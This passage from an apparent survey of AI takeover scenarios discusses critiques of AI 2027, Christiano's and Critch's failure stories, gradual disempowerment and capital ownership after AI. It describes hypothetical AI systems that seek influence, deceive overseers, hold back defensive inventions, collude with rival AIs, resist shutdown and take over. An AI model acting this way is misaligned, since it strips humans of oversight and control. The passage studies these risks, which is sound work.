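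The story's growth rate also fits poorly with its ending. Growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which shortens the doubling time from 20 years to 20 / 10<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 0.63 years, or seven to eight months. At that rate, the robot economy would grow roughly fivefold between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2030. If it doubled once a year, it would grow less than threefold. Suppose it already covered as much land at the end of 2028 as all the world's towns and cities, around 1% of the total. Eighteen months later it would cover 3–5%, leaving plenty of desert empty. To fill half the world's land in that time, it would have to double about every three months. AI 2027 does treat such speeds as possible eventually, but the crowding that leads to the killing depends on reaching them almost immediately. Slower growth would give people more time to react, although by the earlier waste-heat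 calculation even yearly doublings would become lethal within a couple of decades.

Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner. He adds that extinction scenarios tend to spend tens of thousands of words on superintelligence and only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. This is a fair criticism of how *AI 2027* describes the killing, but less so of how it describes the factories, which have their own appendix.

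### Defences that improve too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, concentrates on the final attack. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in our buildings.

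He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others on average in a population without immunity, so this would be about enough to stop measles spreading. Constant scanning for unfamiliar viruses would make a silent worldwide infection much harder. These measures don't settle whether any disease could kill everyone, but Buterin's argument doesn't require complete protection. He thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a great deal to lose.

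The defences would work only if the attacker didn't control local police and armies, couldn't hack them all at once, and couldn't persuade people that defence was unnecessary. Buterin thinks all three conditions are achievable. He expects software developers with access to very capable AI to find serious bugs in critical programs before release. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have a personal AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. It could be useful even if it were slightly less intelligent than the persuader. If time is short, he suggests giving it first to people who make key decisions: politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others at some companies.

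Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagines that OpenBrain and DeepCent have absorbed or crushed their competitors by then, so the AIs inventing all the new medicine share the same unsuitable goals, and there is no friendly second-strongest AI to install defences such as air filters. Abram Demski similarly commented that the AIs could fail to develop a defence that threatened the takeover, or could produce a bad version of it.

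Kokotajlo suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one he and his colleagues wrote, and that good defences could prevent an instant AI victory. But he doubts those defences could win the war that followed, because a country whose power grid could resist hacking would still have to defeat an army built by the combined industry of America and China.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, questioned whether an AI could hold back defensive inventions without giving itself away. He argued that OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they could ask human experts for the fifty most promising defences and compare that list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would look suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI can already ignore most of the public's ideas for making it more accountable without causing a scandal, because people don't agree on which ones matter. Lukas Finnveden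 thought Kokotajlo's comparison led him to underestimate a company whose staff were united. Kokotajlo accepted that, but said he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted their AI and only a few employees were worried.

Davidson also asked why the AIs would make deals only with each other. One of them could tell humans about the plot in return for a reward, and humans have courts that can enforce their promises. Finnveden liked the idea of such deals but doubted that people would credibly offer a large enough share of future resources. He also expected that humans would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth.

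Most of these replies defend the last step by relying on earlier ones. The attack is easy because by 2030 no independent AI, army or industry is left to oppose it. Buterin's proposals would therefore have to be in place by about 2028, while people could still build and check them without help from Agent-5. Kokotajlo challenged him to write a version of the story showing who would do this and when. Kokotajlo also fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind would lose, but Davidson thinks a six-month lead matters little if the physical equipment for a takeover takes years to build.

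### Moving the date

The AI Futures Project added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for superhuman AI. Their median estimates, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, for example, was 2030. Kokotajlo said in a discussion with Buterin's supporters and critics that he regretted ignoring a colleague who wanted to call it *AI 2028*.

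The original forecast relied heavily on "time horizons", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were doubling every four months or so. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 11 doublings, which would take 44 months at that rate. But if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the total would be

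4 × (1 − 0.9<sup>11</sup>) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 27 months,

and the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months. A small assumption about the shape of the curve can therefore move the forecast by more than a year.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in a later model that used the same measure. People disagree strongly about how far the doublings will speed up, and it isn't clear what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or even whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland and his colleagues now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The AI Futures Project had also drawn a curve in one of the graphs in *AI 2027* incorrectly, and replaced the graph in December 2025.

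The forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In July 2025, changes to the model moved its median date for superhuman programming a year and a half later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

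The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

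All of them now expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. In the original story, these milestones come in August and December 2027. The new forecast relies more on METR's report than on any other single source, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

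The date matters for the rest of the story. Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that more time would allow better defences, so an early superintelligence would find it easier to take over. But faster research at Anthropic doesn't show whether training produces goals like Agent-4's, whether officials would ignore evidence of them, or whether rival AIs would side with each other against humans. It is also very little evidence of how quickly robots can build factories, which in *AI 2027* are producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

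## Failure without a single takeover: Christiano's and Critch's accounts

Sable and Agent-5 plan their takeovers. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano doubted that a catastrophe would involve one powerful AI taking its creators by surprise. He described a slow way and a sudden way for people to lose control of a world that already uses AI everywhere. Two years later, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario in which competition between companies gradually pushes humans out.

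### Getting what you measure

A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since it can search through enormous numbers of strategies but needs a measurable result to identify which ones worked. Institutions would increasingly pursue stand-ins for what people want, such as profit instead of useful products.

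One of his examples is reported crime. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. The city tells an AI system to get that number down. Better patrols would prevent a tenth of the burglaries and reduce the record to 540. A long form that demands receipts would halve the share of victims who report, to 30%. Even if burglars took advantage and committed 1,200 burglaries, the police would record only

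1,200 × 0.3 = 360.

The system chooses the form. Recorded burglary falls by 40% while actual burglary rises by 20%.

The city could catch this by surveying a sample of residents about break-ins at their homes. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while. But a system that also has to produce good survey results may learn to influence the answers, and each new correction makes the arrangement harder for people to understand. Eventually people hand the job of designing corrections to AI systems, which also pursue measurable goals. Law enforcement ends up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens into feeling safe.

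Investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the profits to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People do get richer for a time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Humanity survives and spreads to other stars, but by then its values are only one weak influence among many.

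Companies and governments already chase misleading numbers, and Christiano says that in the short term the damage would look much like ordinary lobbying. It would become a permanent loss of control only if manipulation improved faster than people's ability to detect it. AI could also help with detection, for instance by making honest surveys cheap, and Christiano doesn't estimate which would improve faster. In a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he accepted that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each.

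### A shock that sets off many failures

The sudden version begins with training, where developers keep whichever systems perform well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also perform well, to get people to rely on it. Developers therefore can't tell from good results whether a system shares their goals.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intended. But training changes a system in small steps, so it might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to seek influence effectively. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that nearly all systems would seek influence even if developers tried hard to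 prevent it.

Getting rid of influence-seeking systems would be difficult, because any test of trustworthiness also rewards systems that only seem trustworthy. In *AI 2027*, human researchers can still catch Agent-4, but Christiano worries about a time when people need AI systems to do the checking, because those systems might also be seeking influence.

At first these systems mostly behave well, because being useful gets them more work. Occasionally an automated company steals money and disappears, or a police system starts seizing resources and resists shutdown. People deal with these failures, and if they do so well enough, they may never see a medium-sized disaster that would frighten them into depending less on AI.

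In Christiano's account, society eventually reaches a point where it couldn't recover if many automated systems failed together, which he calls a correlated automation failure. From then on, influence-seeking systems have more to gain from what they could control after a collapse than from cooperating. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems fail. Their failures worsen the disturbance, so other systems face conditions unlike anything in their training and fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes that add to the disturbance.

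Correlation makes simultaneous failure far more likely. Suppose a country relies on 100 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least half fail together is below one in 10⁷⁰. If all 100 are copies of one model and share a flaw that appears in 1% of crises, the chance that they all fail together is 1%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* adds that such failures are hard to spot. Companies often use one language model to check another's work, and when both have the same flaw, the checking model agrees with the mistake.

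Failures already spread between services that seem unrelated. Woods (2025) cites the outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business on 20 October 2025, when one breakdown cut off critical services for many unconnected organisations. Engineers restored the services, so the outage is evidence that a shock can spread through shared infrastructure, but not that society would be unable to recover.

Whether society could recover depends on why the systems fail. If they break down in unfamiliar conditions, people can repair or replace them. The loss becomes permanent only if enough of them are influence-seekers that people can't remove. These wouldn't need to coordinate beforehand, because each could see the crisis and act on it separately, like depositors in a bank run. Christiano also describes a version without any visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order, their automated forces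 ignore it, and the leaders' attempts to respond fail in the same way.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. The main one has four stages.

1. Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and sometimes the chief executive's. Firms that hold back fall behind.
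2. Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops software that can do engineering and improve the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
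3. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the trail of payments. Antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, but goods are cheap and plentiful. Even the firms' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
4. People eventually become certain that the companies' goals don't fit human survival. By then they depend on the companies' facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

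Critch does not explain what the companies do with these resources or how long they take to deplete them. Oxygen would probably last longest. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of it, and burning fossil fuels uses about 4 × 10¹³ kilograms a year. At that rate, it would last about 30,000 years. A fast-growing machine economy would make farmland scarce, or the climate unbearable, much sooner.

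In a faster version of the story, factories that build other factories take six hours to assemble, and each produces five more a day. If every factory covered a hectare and none shut down, the descendants of a single one would cover all the world's land in about 13 days. This is vastly faster than the robot economy in *AI 2027*, which had trouble with supply chains even at its slower pace. Critch takes no position on how quickly the story could happen.

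### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Critch retells the production web story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers, or banks automating themselves instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever firm automates next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, a pattern among many people, firms or machines that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step, even if someone interferes with part of it.

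A group walking to a restaurant is a simple example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times. Someone who wanted to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Similarly, shutting down one reckless AI company might achieve little if its competitors took over its customers.

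In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other by using AI to watch each other's weapons and by threatening all-out retaliation. One country's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. This can happen whether the system retaliates automatically or misinforms human officers who have orders to retaliate.

Critch keeps the competitive pressure the same in every version of the production web, so the versions illustrate what he means by robustness but do not test it. He notes that policy researchers have found historical cases in which competition raised safety standards. He also thinks some robust processes could protect people, such as competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

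### Where the unsuitable values are

Sable's goals belong to one system. In Christiano's slow version, millions of systems each pursue a number that stands in for what people want, and replacing any one of them would change little. In his sudden version, the unsuitable goals belong to particular influence-seeking systems, possibly from many developers. Critch attributes much of the failure to competition. Each firm's AI might satisfy that firm's directors while the firms together produce a result that none of the directors wanted.

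The two accounts imply different remedies. Christiano presents his two failures as what happens if researchers don't learn to build AI that tries to do what its users want. Critch also wants AI systems that strongly prefer human survival, but he thinks companies and countries need to cooperate in ways that reduce the pressure to produce. He regards the two explanations as compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body.

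### Would well-aligned AI prevent the production web?

Christiano challenged Critch on this in the comments under the post. He asked why a company's AI would pursue production for its own sake if it were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that a company with a well-aligned AI would automate just as fully and trade with the same partners, but would use the proceeds as its owners wished. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories, and it would explain to the board what was going wrong.

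Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop checking in so often. Meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to go ahead without them, even though it warns that its decisions will then fit their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never manage to agree. This is the same kind of prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein described between humans and AIs.

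He also argued that alignment is a matter of degree. Small flaws could build up if every decision lost a little of what people cared about and nobody corrected the losses, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times comes to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In practice, some errors would cancel out and owners would notice others. Christiano agreed that alignment is a matter of degree, but he didn't accept that the systems in the story were nearly aligned. To him, an AI that behaves well only when its owners can check, and knows that its other actions will lead to their deaths, was a central example of misalignment.

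They also disagreed about how much it would cost a company to look after people. Critch expects firms that only accumulate resources to outgrow firms that spend some on human purposes. Christiano thinks this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that if the average savings rate were 99% and one person saved 95%, that person's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If income is proportional to wealth, the loss is even smaller. The person's wealth grows by a factor of

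10,000<sup>0.95/0.99</sup> ≈ 6,900,

so their share falls by about 31%. But if they saved only 25%, which Christiano gave as the current global rate, their share would fall to about a thousandth of what it was. His argument therefore applies to people who own something and save nearly all the income from it. In such a rich economy they could do that and still live well, but people who owned nothing would have no share to protect.

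Critch replied that people who cared about human values might still invest in ruthless firms or copy them, because that would be the easiest way to keep up. Christiano asked why the ruthless firms would be ahead, and Critch never gave an example that satisfied him. But Critch wrote that "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and Christiano said they broadly agreed.

Christiano is right that the machines in the story are misaligned, since they carry on while their owners run out of food. Critch better explains why anyone would keep using them. How much competition matters depends on how much alignment slows an AI down. Boards can have both safety and profit if an AI that reliably serves its owners is almost as fast as one that doesn't. If it is much slower, each board will be tempted to use the less reliable AI unless its rivals agree to hold back too.

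Another commenter suggested that a war could start even if the AIs were loyal, because leaders might trust systems that were bad at military bargaining and those systems might recommend automatic threats in good faith. Shulman, also in the discussion, doubted that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems that incompetent.

An AI's loyalty to its owners also does not protect other people. An AI that perfectly served a company's shareholders could still buy up the land and water that others needed, unless governments protected those people.

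### Why owners, voters and states might not step in

Shulman thought governments would. In 2021 the combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan was over $40 trillion, and China's was over $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and there would be few enough leaders to make a deal. Shulman added that this could change if AI allowed small countries or firms to match the great powers before anyone could block them. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction, compared with at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

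In Christiano's slow version, people don't have those honest advisers. Voters vaguely sense that something is wrong, but the reforms they push for mostly don't address the cause. A state that slows down anyway soon falls behind economically and militarily.

In Critch's account, governments understand more but have few good options. In one version, countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance. When some people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the fast version, the automated organisations give many homeowners free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to discourage them from supporting regulation.

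Neither account fully explains why people fail to intervene in the years before that. Shareholders can replace directors, and a parliament can rewrite an antitrust law that has stopped working. The first automated factories are on some country's territory and use its power grid. Critch's story requires every major government to fail to intervene in time, while Christiano's requires most people to misunderstand what is happening until it is too late. Later work on gradual disempowerment examines why a state might stop responding to its citizens, a question both men mostly leave aside.

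In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why a late change of mind might not help. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way of getting it done. The AI workers could also stop people from taking the work back, and would mostly want to.

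## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence over economy, culture and state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies need them as workers and customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need is a large part of why institutions serve people as well as they do. If AI met the need instead, people might slowly lose their influence while every institution kept running. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what must be true for a gain in AI's power to become a loss of human power. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, this would happen because institutions would stop depending on people.

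People influence institutions through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, but also without trying. A bakery that wants customers has to make bread people will eat, and a government that wants skilled workers has to pay for schools. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

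States have seized property, taken away rights and carried out genocides. But even the worst of them relied on people, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. AI could remove that limit by making states less reliant on people.

### When the economy no longer needs workers

In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people, who can buy them because they also earn wages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, so displaced workers may have no other work to move to. People would then have less to spend, and companies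 would have less reason to make what people want, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

As in Critch's production web, competition could push companies to replace people with AI even if none of them wanted to. Employers also have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AI. Some people will adjust before the technology arrives. For example, a student who expects AI to read medical scans may decide against ten years of training as a radiologist. The resulting shortage would give hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

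The danger could remain even while wages are high. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about wages, though he agrees that workers will become less important. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do any valuable work, given enough computing power. Growth depends on some kinds of work, such as producing food and energy, and he proves that computers eventually do all of these. People may keep other jobs, perhaps in the arts or hospitality. In the simplest case, where computers do some of every kind of work, total output is

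*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *L*).

Here *Q* is the economy's total computing power, *L* is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker, and *A* is what each unit of computing power produces. Labour's share of output is *L* / (*Q* + *L*). Once *Q* is a hundred times *L*, this share is about 1%. Each worker still earns as much as before, because a worker's wage equals the value of the computing power their work saves. Restrepo finds that average wages stay higher than they were before such AI existed.

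The formula also shows how workers could lose their leverage even if they kept their pay. Today a general strike would stop almost everything, because most machines need operators. In Restrepo's economy, with *Q* at a hundred times *L*, output would fall by only 1% if everyone stopped working.

Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but direct a shrinking part of the economy. They could be very comfortable. *By Default Capital Will Matter More Than Ever After AGI* calculates that after 16 doublings of American billionaires' wealth, which would take 16 years at one doubling a year, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. The billionaires would decide whether anyone received the money.

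In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and companies stop making necessities because other products are more profitable, though entertainment might still be cheap. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to industrially farmed cattle, which neither understand nor influence the systems that feed them. Restrepo's production model has no separate term for land, so it doesn't test whether machines could price people out of food.

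### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution in which recipes, songs, religions and political ideas compete for attention, and the ones that spread best survive. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, an idea that destroyed the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another, a harmful idea could keep spreading among those systems after the people it harmed are gone.

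An early example in *Gradual Disempowerment* is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and much of its spread came from people who found it fascinating. The example shows that AI models can preserve a cultural pattern, but this is still far from a culture that no longer needs people.

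People would have good reasons to let AI into their culture. It can offer patient teaching, therapy and company to people who can't get as much of these as they need from other humans, and a growing number of users already describe AI models as close friends. But AI could test messages much faster than people can learn to resist them. Societies took decades to get used to email spam and online propaganda.

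The milder outcome might resemble the position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists produce elaborate traditional work and reach larger audiences, but their cultures have little influence over the countries around them. Human culture could similarly flourish while AI systems produced most of what people read and watched.

It is hard to say when influence of this kind becomes a loss of control, since people have always shaped one another's desires. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI. A high figure would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't by itself show a loss of control, since people might have chosen AI-made songs because they liked them.

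### States that can live without taxpayers

Rulers have often given people schools and rights because they needed soldiers, taxes and skilled workers. The sociologist Charles Tilly saw this dependence as a main reason governments became more responsive. Even a dictator needs police officers, who come from the population and can refuse to fire on it.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government to a rentier state, which is funded largely by outside income such as oil revenue. Such a government needs to tax its citizens less, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. The government can also use the money to keep powerful families and the army loyal. AI profits could have the same effects. If most tax revenue came from a few AI companies, a government would lose little by neglecting everyone else's education and health.

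The comparison probably understates the danger in one respect. An oil state still needs human officials, police and soldiers, and an uprising can bring it down. AI could do the officials' work, predict protests before they grew and operate weapons in place of soldiers, who can refuse orders. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive large oil revenues. Norway still taxes and depends on its workers, though, and nobody knows how its institutions would fare if it didn't.

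Governments might give up human involvement for the same reason companies do, since a country that kept humans in charge of defence and economic planning could fall behind its rivals. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones.

### How each loss speeds up the others

The economy, culture and the state can keep one another in check. Voters elect governments that regulate companies, and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing people with AI could do the same, then use friendlier laws to grow even richer.

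Some remedies would move the problem from one part of society to another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everybody an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer depend on them for taxes. Citizens could demand more direct democracy, but policy would then depend more on voters' beliefs, which AI-made media might shape. The government could regulate the media to protect voters, but this would give it more power over what people think.

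Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to plan it, or anyone to exploit people's reliance on AI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Agent-5 deliberately exploits that reliance. A manager might buy AI software to cut costs, a minister might ask an AI to draft a budget, and a lonely person might talk to one every evening. People could lose influence even if all three systems did exactly what their users wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

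Christiano objected to Critch that a well-aligned AI would warn its owners of the danger. The objection also applies to gradual disempowerment, but an AI that faithfully helped a ruling party stay in power would still weaken everyone else.

The loss could become permanent because people would have little money of their own, strikes would achieve nothing, and the police would not need their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues add that people need a lot of resources to live well, so the process could plausibly end in extinction. They quote Critch's much more specific 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely with the last deaths in the 2040s.

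*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can still intervene, and proposes measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, taxing AI revenue, and limiting what AI systems may own or decide. But it says such limits would probably be temporary, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. It also says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

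### Would people still own everything?

People who earned nothing from work might still own factories, land and shares, and live on the returns. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that this would keep them in charge. Millidge compares them to the landowning aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, and the new industries badly needed investment. Yet within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, often without violence.

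One reason was that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories brought in far more money than farmland, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. The owners of today's houses and established companies could miss out too if most new wealth came from AI systems and computing power. They would struggle to protect themselves by investing in everything, because ordinary investors can't buy shares in most new firms.

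Owners may also fail to recognise what their property is worth. A landlord who knew farming but not manufacturing couldn't tell how much a factory site would earn, so the industrialist paid less than he was willing to and kept the difference. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up capital through many such bargains. Even shareholders who own a whole company have limited control over its managers, because the managers know more about the business. AI managers would have a far greater knowledge advantage, so people could lose control of their wealth long before they lost legal ownership of it.

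Small losses add up if they all go in one direction. Suppose humans lose 1% of their share of all wealth to AI owners in every round of investment and get nothing back. After *n* rounds they have 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> of their original share, so they have about half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of the value created in real economic revolutions. If humans lost half their share in each round, they would have less than 1% of their original share after seven rounds.

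If a tax also returned 9% of the AI owners' share to humans in each round, the human share would instead settle at 90%. So Millidge's forecast depends partly on whether a government could and would collect such a tax.

One reader of the essay on LessWrong objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this overlooks the many noble families that lost their position, since nobles made up about 2% of Europe's population in the 18th century. Both could be right, and the surviving fortunes don't contradict Millidge, who expects many people to become richer as their influence shrinks.

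A better objection in the same discussion is that owners might have AI systems loyal to them and as capable as any others. It would be as if aristocrats with a certain share of the capital also had that share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. The aristocrats would no longer bargain at a disadvantage or have trouble controlling their managers. Millidge's argument is much weaker in that case, provided nobody takes the property by force. Loyal AI systems would still leave out people who owned nothing to begin with.

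*The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* also uses the comparison with aristocrats but draws a more hopeful conclusion, that humans and AIs might come to share power peacefully and both benefit. Most people were better off, after all, once the aristocrats lost power. Whether sharing power would be a catastrophe for humans depends on how much power they kept and whether anything protected it.

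### How fast a share can shrink

Suppose humans control 99% of all wealth and AI systems control 1%, but AI-controlled wealth grows faster. If the two grow continuously at yearly rates *h* and *a*, their shares are equal when

99e<sup>*ht*</sup> = e<sup>*at*</sup>, so *t* = ln 99 / (*a* − *h*) ≈ 4.6 / (*a* − *h*).

With a gap of 10 percentage points, the shares become equal after about 46 years. The change is easy to miss at first, since humans still control 93% after 20 years and 83% after 30. They may also be getting richer. If their wealth grows at 5% a year, it will have grown tenfold by the time the shares are equal.

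A gap of 66 points shortens the wait to about 7 years. That is roughly the gap if AI-controlled wealth doubles every year, as the robot economy in *AI 2027* more or less does, while human wealth grows at 3%. (Doubling every year is a continuous rate of ln 2, or about 69%.)

The calculation assumes that AI systems decide how to reinvest the returns on the wealth they control, and that none of this wealth passes back to humans. Control here does not depend on legal ownership. Shares in an AI-run company count as human-controlled if their owners can take the dividends or sell, and as AI-controlled if the AI reinvests every dividend and nobody can overrule it.

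Better investment by AI would therefore not create a gap by itself, because people who could buy into the same businesses would earn the same returns. A gap could still open if people saved less, as in Christiano's reply to Critch. If both sides earned 15% but people spent two-thirds of their returns on living, AI-controlled wealth would grow 10 points faster. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents an argument for no gap, in which AI gives everyone equally good investment advice, so everyone's wealth grows at the same rate and the shares stay fixed. This also requires everyone to save at the same rate.

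### Human owners, but which humans?

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect capital to receive nearly all income eventually, but they think people will own it. Historically, capital has received only 20–40% of income in developed countries because it needs workers. Extra tools add little when there is nobody to use them. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once robots can use the tools, owners can keep adding more without running out of workers.

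Trammell and Patel disagree with Millidge mainly about entrepreneurs. In his comparison, newcomers start businesses and overtake the old owners. Trammell and Patel assume that AI entrepreneurs will be property, so their profits will go to their owners. New human founders will then no longer be able to work their way up, and wealth will concentrate among the richest people and their heirs, especially those who save the most.

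This could disempower most people even if no AI ever owned anything. The wealthiest 1% of American households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. Trammell and Patel think a democracy could share out the returns more easily than it can today, because it would no longer have to reward hard work. But owners could move their capital abroad very quickly. If an investor sent all new investment to a low-tax country, it would take about a decade to have twice as much there as at home if capital earned 5% a year, and one year if it earned 100%.

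They also dispute that people must be economically useful to keep political power. Just as people who stopped doing physical work took up exercise to stay fit, a society could find other ways to spread power when work no longer does. They suggest that people might keep power because they could still cause a great deal of damage, for example with engineered diseases.

One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in the comments that diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat worked, the state would have a reason to keep its human population small and closely controlled. This convincingly answers the example, but it doesn't rule out other ways of spreading power. The co-author also repeated Millidge's argument that AIs would end up owning the capital.

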